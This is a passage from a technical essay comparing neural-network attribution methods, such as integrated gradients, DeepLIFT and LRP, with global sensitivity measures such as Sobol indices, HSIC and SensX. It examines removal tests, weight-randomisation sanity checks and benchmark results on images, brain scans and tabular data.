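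To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels to 0 and recorded what share they had to delete before the network's accuracy fell to chance. The order reversed on this test, with accuracy falling to chance after fewer deletions for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, LRP and the gradient times the input than for the four sensitivity methods.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the reversal to the strong correlation between neighbouring voxels. A mental state may activate a large region, but the network can recognise it from a few voxels and ignore the rest as redundant, much as the network that predicted a slope's movement from groundwater could ignore the rain. A faithful explanation of the network will then leave out most of the region. They advise using DeepLIFT or a similar method to understand the network, and sensitivity methods to understand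 the brain.

I find the first half of the advice more convincing. The derivative is also zero for a voxel that the network ignores, so a gradient map cannot recover parts of the region that the network never uses. It can mark voxels that the network would respond to but that had values near zero in a particular scan. If this is why the gradient maps look more like the brain studies, the agreement depends on the network spreading its weights widely, and another network might not. A researcher who wants to know which voxels are active in a mental state can already use the standard analysis that the maps were compared with.

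Gradient times input also shows where the difference in faithfulness comes from. It uses the same derivative as the plain gradient and no other information about the layers, yet it scored similarly to DeepLIFT and LRP. The test deletes a voxel by setting it to 0, which has no effect if the voxel is already 0. Multiplying by the input gives such a voxel a score of 0, while the plain gradient may rank it first, so that it is deleted early without changing the output.

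### Objections to the removal test

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had pointed out that a prediction may fall only because the damaged input looks strange. Thomas and colleagues saw a clear sign of this problem when deleting voxels sometimes pushed accuracy below chance. If deletion only removed information, accuracy would stop falling at chance. They suggest that the network consistently classified the damaged scans as another mental state.

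Comparing each method with a random order, as Samek and colleagues did, is a partial answer. Every order damages the same number of pixels, so the amount of damage cannot explain why one does better. But the orders damage different places, and a ranking might do better because it puts random colours where they look most like evidence for another class.

The researcher must also choose what replaces the deleted input and how much to delete at once. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and scored each part by the change in output. The scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Neither small nor large squares are correct, because small ones leave neighbouring pixels that carry the same information and large ones mix several effects.

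Another objection is that the test favours methods that resemble it. This is true of one-at-a-time removal when the test deletes one input. It is partly true of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT when their baseline is zero and the test also sets inputs to zero, since their scores then describe the change that the test makes. Samek and colleagues deny that LRP had such an advantage. Their test does not depend on LRP's rule that total relevance stays the same in every layer, and they replaced pixels with random colours, not zeros. They think the setup slightly disadvantaged LRP, which was designed for classifiers where an output of 0 means complete uncertainty. Their defence seems right, but a deletion test still suits methods that estimate what the present input contributed, which the gradient is not meant to do.

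One could retrain the network on damaged images so that they no longer differ from its training data. But the retrained network may rely on other inputs, in which case the test no longer evaluates explanations of the original network's prediction. Sarpong and Commey point out that debugging, user trust, regulation and scientific discovery each call for different criteria, so a better result in the removal test supports a claim about only one kind of use.

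### Randomising the weights

A heat map that outlines the object in a photograph may not explain the network's output, because an edge detector would draw a similar outline without using the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the scores before and after. If the scores hardly change, they cannot depend on what the network learned. The second compares the scores for a properly trained network with those for a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

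They ran the checks on Inception v3 and on smaller networks, including MLPs trained on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized.

The maps from integrated gradients and from the gradient times the input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

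The factor that helps these methods in the removal test causes the trouble here. Suppose an image has only four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient, random network | −2 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |

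Ranking the pixels by the absolute value of each gradient gives exactly opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1. When the gradients are multiplied by the pixel values, the correlation between the absolute scores is 0.78, because both products are zero wherever the image is black. The correlation between the signed scores is −0.78.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an earlier, shorter version of the work, which had reported that integrated gradients barely changed on MNIST. They blamed this result on ignoring the signs of the scores and on counting pixels whose score has to be zero because they match the black baseline, as nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image do. They showed that two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries in each is set to zero. When they left out the black pixels, the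 correlation between the absolute scores fell to about 0.4, the same as when the image is multiplied by random numbers. When they kept all the pixels and the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

The reply refutes the claim that integrated gradients ignore the weights, and the longer paper's own results with the signs kept support the reply. But a doctor judges a heat map by eye, without computing a rank correlation, and Adebayo and colleagues are right that someone doing this could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that heat maps need more careful design, and say they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

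Later work has made the check look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its result depends on the data. In tasks built so that only one of several objects determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that does not modify the gradients during backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights.

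On the brain scans, Thomas and colleagues found that the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and the DeepLIFT version of SHAP changed the most under both checks. Guided backpropagation thus passed a check that it had failed on photographs. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and the gradient times the input changed less, and the shared input may again be the reason. Thomas and colleagues compared the maps by mutual information, which counts any dependence between two sets of scores, even if their sizes are related but their signs are not.

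A method can pass this check and still explain an output poorly. For example, the gradient of the small network at (1, 1) depends entirely on the weights, but it is zero for both of the inputs that produced the output. The check can rule out a method, but it cannot show which of the remaining methods explains an output best.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In the newer comparisons the plain gradient still tends to come last in removal tests, though gradient-based methods as a group do better. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports two versions of pixel flipping, a removal test in which a lower score is better:

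| Method | PF5 | PF20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6.33 | 5.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.05 | 5.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.97 | 5.29 |
| LRP, basic rule with a stabilising term | 5.94 | 4.91 |
| LRP, with extra weight on positive contributions | 5.65 | 4.43 |

LRP again outperforms the gradient, as it did in the 2015 comparison. SmoothGrad, which only averages gradients at nearby points, performs about as well as DeepLIFT, so much of the plain gradient's weakness may be noise from using a single point. In the second column, the choice of LRP rule matters more than the choice between SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT. This fits Anders and colleagues' advice to choose the rule by type of layer.

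*DeepFaith* (2025) ranks explanation methods by ten measures of faithfulness, where a lower rank is better. On three networks that classify OCT scans (images of tissue made with light), integrated gradients had average ranks of 7.8, 7.6 and 4.8, compared with 13.2, 11.0 and 12.8 for the plain gradient. But on the first of these tasks, the gradient times the input did better than integrated gradients, with an average rank of 5.7. The ten measures are also not independent, since several of them, such as deletion, insertion and region perturbation, are variants of the removal test.

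The order did not hold when researchers judged the scores by location. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested networks on brain images with targets whose location in the brain is known, such as the thickness of the insula, a fold of the cortex. LRP with standard rules marked many areas outside the right region, and GradCAM often missed the region itself. SmoothGrad marked less outside the region than LRP and found the region more reliably than GradCAM. Marks outside the insula are a serious fault if the network uses only the insula. But the network may have learned to estimate the insula's thickness partly from other regions that vary with it. A faithful map should then mark those regions too, and the test would count them as errors. Deleting the marked areas outside the insula and checking whether the prediction changes would help distinguish these cases.

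## Global sensitivity analysis applied to deep networks

The comparisons on photographs and brain scans tested gradients and attribution methods but no Sobol indices. Computing a separate index for every pixel value with 512 base points would take about 77 million runs of the network. The amount of computation explains why researchers left Sobol indices out, but it isn't evidence that the indices explain deep networks badly. Several groups have since reduced the computation enough to test such measures.

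### Sobol indices for the regions of one picture

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, score regions of a picture instead of single pixel values:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of 11 by 11 cells.
2. Draw random masks, each of which gives every cell a number between 0 and 1. A cell with a 1 keeps its pixels, a cell with a 0 turns black, and the numbers in between darken it partially.
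3. Use the masks as the rows of tables A and B in the usual Sobol procedure, with one column per cell, and form the mixed tables.
4. Run the network on the picture under every mask, and compute each cell's total index from the outputs.
5. Smooth the 121 indices into a heat map the size of the picture.

With 32 base points, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. Grouping the pixels cuts the 77 million runs by a factor of about 1,200, and using fewer base points cuts them by another factor of 16. Fel and colleagues can use so few base points partly because they draw the masks from a sequence that covers the range more evenly than random numbers do.

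The masks also turn a global measure into an explanation of one prediction, because they vary the brightness of the cells in a particular picture. Suppose the two inputs of the network y = min(1, x1 + x2) are two regions, both with the value 1. Masks between 0 and 1 then produce every input between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each region gets the total index of 0.6 calculated earlier, although the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. At (0.3, 0.3), the masked inputs always sum to less than 1, and each region gets 0.5. But the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) also gives each region 0.6 at (1, 1), so the heat map still doesn't show whether one region alone would be enough to produce the output.

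### Results against other attribution methods

Fel and colleagues ran the removal (deletion) test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They also report the reverse test, insertion, which starts from a blank picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. A good method has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50V2 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50V2 |
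|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.233 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.363 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.264 |
| GradCAM | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.524 |
| Covering one region at a time | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.154 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.546 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.370 |

RISE is another model-agnostic method. It applies thousands of random masks to the image, each covering about half of it, and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output for the masked image.

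Fel and colleagues say that their Sobol index method matches integrated gradients in the deletion test. It did slightly better on ResNet50V2, but integrated gradients did better on the other three networks. In the insertion test, the Sobol method did better than integrated gradients on all four networks but clearly worse than RISE and GradCAM. Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it tests pictures close to the blank baseline. However, their masks darken the picture by half on average, so it is not obvious that deletion suits the method better.

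These results are still good evidence that a variance-based measure can work on a deep network. The measure beat the plain gradient in both tests on nearly every network, though the margin on EfficientNet's deletion test was only 0.001. It took 6.4 seconds per picture, about half as long as RISE but 200 times as long as a gradient.

Covering one region at a time did much worse than a random order in the deletion test on all four networks. Missing some interactions should not make a ranking worse than chance, so the implementation may have had an error. A better comparison is between the two Sobol indices. On ResNet50V2, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.121 when cells were ranked by total index and 0.170 when they were ranked by first-order index, which is almost as high as for the plain gradient. Fel and colleagues conclude that interactions between regions are essential. Noise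 may explain part of the gap, since the 121 first-order indices must average less than 1% of the variance each, and 32 base points are very few for estimating such small shares.

Sobol indices have no sign, so a region that counts against the predicted class can score as high as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested a version that takes its sign from the change in output when only that region is covered. This brings back the saturation problem. In the small network at (1, 1), covering one region doesn't change the output, so the signed score is 0 instead of 0.6. In a large network the change is rarely exactly zero, but the sign of a tiny change means little.

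The choice of masks can matter as much as the choice of measure. On film reviews, where masks remove words, removing one word at a time had the best deletion scores. On BERT, one of the two networks, it scored 0.531, compared with 0.598 for the signed Sobol index (lower is better). Fel and colleagues attribute this to their masks, which removed half of the words on average. With masks that kept 95% of the words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527.

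Model-agnostic methods also run on newer architectures on which some network-specific methods fail. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 existing methods on ten image networks. Classic LRP could not run on any of the modern networks, and on one of them GradCAM was worse than random guessing at pointing to the object. RISE, a model-agnostic method, ran on all ten, with an accuracy between 68% and 92%.

### What grouping loses

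In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 121 cells contains about 1,240 input values, and a mask darkens them together. The cell's index therefore measures the effect of darkening the whole cell and does not show which pixels in it matter.

Opposite effects within a cell can also cancel. Take the network y = x1 − x2 + x3, with all inputs equal to 1 and x1 and x2 in the same cell. Darkening that cell to a level M leaves the output at M − M + 1 = 1, so the cell's total index is zero and x3 appears to be the only input that matters. The zero comes from the shared mask rather than from grouping the two inputs, since the group would account for two thirds of the variance if x1 and x2 could vary separately.

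A square grid also ignores the outlines of objects, so a cell may contain half an ear and a piece of sky. *Less is More* (2025) instead uses regions of similar neighbouring pixels, found with the SLICO algorithm. It reports beating a sampled measure of dependence by 34.5% in the deletion test and 47.0% in the insertion test. But it also uses a different method to choose the important regions, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from their shape.

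The baseline problem remains as well, since darkening the penguin's black back changes nothing and gives it a Sobol index of zero.

### A cheaper measure of dependence

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replace the variance with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the strength of any kind of dependence between two quantities. They cover each region with probability one half and measure how strongly the network's output depends on whether the region is covered. They use the same masked pictures for every region, so they don't need mixed tables. They report that the method is up to eight times faster than the best earlier model-agnostic methods and equally faithful.

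A region's individual HSIC score can miss interactions that a total Sobol index includes. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise, covering either region doesn't change the probability of a 1, so both regions score zero. Novello and colleagues therefore derive a score for pairs of regions that needs no further runs of the network. But a grid of 121 cells has 7,260 pairs, and larger groups would need their own scores.

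Sampled measures such as HSIC can also fail for reasons other than the computation needed to run the network. In *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models*, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) tested HSIC on a weighted sum whose first input has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The HSIC indices ranked the inputs correctly when there were 5 or 15 of them, but with 50 inputs and 5,000 samples, the total HSIC indices made all the inputs look equally influential, although the first has a Sobol index of 0.61 and the last almost zero.

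The calculation compares each pair of cases by multiplying one similarity factor per input. With many inputs, the product for a case compared with itself becomes so large that the other comparisons barely affect the result. Larsen and Alexanderian solve this by widening the range over which two values count as similar, in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. Novello and colleagues' scores for single regions should not have this problem, because each uses only that region's factor.

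### SensX, without grouping

Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2025), in *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning*, a preprint, score every pixel value separately. Their method, SensX, adapts one that Max Morris proposed in 1991, which changes one input at a time from many starting points. SensX always starts from the case it has to explain:

1. Find how far the inputs must move before larger random changes make little further difference to the network's median confidence. This sets the range for the next steps.
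2. Pick a random end point within that range.
3. Walk from the case to the end point by changing one input at a time, in random order.
4. At each step, divide the size of the change in confidence by the size of the change in the input.
5. Repeat with new end points and average the results for each input.

In the small network, a walk from (1, 1) to (0, 0) gives 0 to the input that changes first and 1 to the other, so each input averages 0.5 over the two orders. If SensX kept the signs and did not divide by the change in the input, its scores would be the negatives of Shapley values with random baselines. The division makes the scores depend on the units of the inputs, as derivatives do.

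Aggarwal and colleagues tested SensX on four simulated classification problems with ten inputs each, two to five of which determined the label. In one problem, the tenth input determines whether the label depends on inputs 1 to 4 or on inputs 5 to 8, so the relevant inputs differ between cases. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers on each problem, scored 1,000 test cases, and counted how often the highest-ranked inputs were all relevant. They repeated this with 100 random seeds.

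SensX had higher median accuracy than SHAP in every comparison, by up to 52%, and was 21 to 158 times faster. SensX's developers ran this benchmark themselves and compared SensX only with SHAP, not with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP or any other network-specific method. They chose SHAP partly because, they say, it unifies methods such as DeepLIFT in theory, but that theoretical link does not establish how accurate or fast DeepLIFT would have been.

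The benchmark also doesn't show why SHAP did worse. Ten inputs form only 1,024 groups, so exact Shapley values for a given baseline take 1,024 runs. SHAP may have done worse because of its baselines rather than because it sampled too few groups. The running times depend on the software as well as the methods, and SensX uses compiled code that runs many steps in parallel.

Aggarwal and colleagues then applied SensX to two vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information between them. These networks recognised smiles and eyeglasses from 150,528 input values. For one picture, SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory, while SensX needed at most 10 gigabytes. But a single SensX walk takes 150,529 runs of the network, nearly as many as a Sobol analysis needs per base point, and up to seven minutes on a powerful graphics processor. At 100 walks,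 the fewest they tried on the simulated problems, one picture could take almost 12 hours.

For the smile network, the highest scores lay around the mouth. Randomly changing the top 1,514 values, 1% of the total, brought the median confidence below 50%. For the eyeglasses network, the same drop required changing 38,579 values. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how many values would have to be changed if they were picked at random or ranked by gradient, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether SensX ranks pixels better than a method that needs much less computation.

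At full resolution, the heat maps showed a regular pattern that an 11-by-11 grid would hide. It matched the network's patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with higher scores at their edges and centres. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the architecture is biased towards these positions. If so, the pattern should also appear in gradients averaged over many pictures, which would be quick to check.

### Six global measures on handwritten digits

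Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, compared global measures with one another. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99% accuracy and scored its 784 pixels with six methods:

| Method | What it measures | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol | Shares of the output's variance | 300 |
| FAST | The same shares, by varying each input at its own frequency | 100 |
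| RBD-FAST | The same, with a shared frequency and shuffled samples | 400 |
| Morris | Average effect of changing one input from many points | 50 |
| DGSM | Mean squared derivative | 1,000 |
| Delta | How much fixing an input shifts the output's distribution | 1,000 |

They then classified the test images using only the 84 highest-ranked pixels, then the top 184, and so on up to all 784. A good ranking should give high accuracy with few pixels, and low accuracy when only the lowest-ranked pixels are used. The Morris scores and the total Sobol index did best, with Morris ahead for the smallest set. DGSM and the total FAST index gave inconsistent results.

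The methods gave almost the same accuracy with the top 684 pixels, but this is weak evidence that they agree, because any method that discards 100 pixels from the black margins will do well. With 84 pixels, where the choice of pixels matters, the methods differed noticeably.

FAST and DGSM may have failed partly because of sampling. Sadeghi and Matwin note that FAST becomes less accurate as the number of inputs grows, yet they used only 100 samples for it. They chose each method's sample size separately to balance accuracy against computing time, so the comparison does not show how the methods would perform with equal numbers of runs. DGSM squares the derivatives, so a few steep cases can dominate the average, and more samples may not fix this. The comparison included no network-specific method, so it cannot show whether the Morris scores would beat integrated gradients on the same digits.

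### Small networks, where cost is not the problem

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used Sobol indices to analyze a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The network had one hidden layer of ten units and was 82.5% accurate on 200 test patients. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices, estimated from 65,536 sample points. A new network trained on these three inputs and insulin classified five fewer patients correctly, for an accuracy of about 80%, while one trained on the other four inputs was 69% accurate.

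This supports the ranking, although a retrained network can use its inputs differently from the original. Miao and Matveev also compare the result with principal component analysis, which ranked glucose, body mass index, insulin and blood pressure highest. That agreement provides little evidence about the network, because principal component analysis depends only on how the inputs vary together, not on the network or the diagnosis.

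They did not apply Sobol indices to their image networks and considered doing so practically impossible, even for pictures with 3,072 input values. The calculation would indeed take about 200 million network runs with 65,536 base points, but about 98,000 with the 32 base points that Fel and colleagues used. Grouping the pixels would have reduced the number of runs much further.

For lung ultrasound, Miao and Matveev instead used activation maximisation, which adjusts a picture until the network's output for a chosen class is as high as possible. It emphasised features that doctors look for, such as bright vertical lines in COVID-19. They found that GradCAM highlighted broader areas and that activation maximisation captured the features better, but they judged this by eye and gave no measure of agreement between the methods. Activation maximisation also shows what the network responds to in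 a class, not which parts of a patient's scan led to the diagnosis.

Even when a global analysis is fast, it can be misleading. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes software that trains MLPs and other models and computes their Sobol indices, which took under a second in one test. For a model that predicts survival on the Titanic, sex was among the inputs with the lowest indices, yet sex and passenger class ranked highest in local explanations of the predictions for two passengers.

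The encoding is a likely cause of the difference between the local and global scores here, though such scores can also differ for good reasons. The software stores sex in two columns, "female" and "male", and its sampling method normally varies each column independently. Suppose a model's score is 0.5·(female − male), so it differs by 1 between women and men. If half of the passengers are women, sex contributes a variance of 0.25. If we draw both columns independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each contributes a twelfth of that, and most of the sampled passengers have an impossible combination of values. Running the model more often wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Treating the two columns as one input with two values would fix the sampling.

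### The steps inside the network

Even accurate indices for all 150,528 values would only relate the inputs to the output. The two networks described earlier compute the same function in different ways, one subtracting 1 after a ReLU unit and the other before it. Sobol indices, SensX and RISE must give both networks the same scores because they use only the outputs, so they cannot show an engineer how a network reached its output.

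An analyst could also treat a hidden unit as the output and compute Sobol indices for it. Miao and Matveev did this for the first hidden layer of the diabetes network and found that blood pressure and insulin had a large influence there but less on the output. This suggests that later weights reduce or cancel the effect, but the indices do not show which, and they do not identify what a unit computes. In the two networks with the same function, the corresponding hidden units are ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 − 1). Each depends only on x1, so x1 has a Sobol index of 1 for both, although one starts to respond at 0 and the other at 1.
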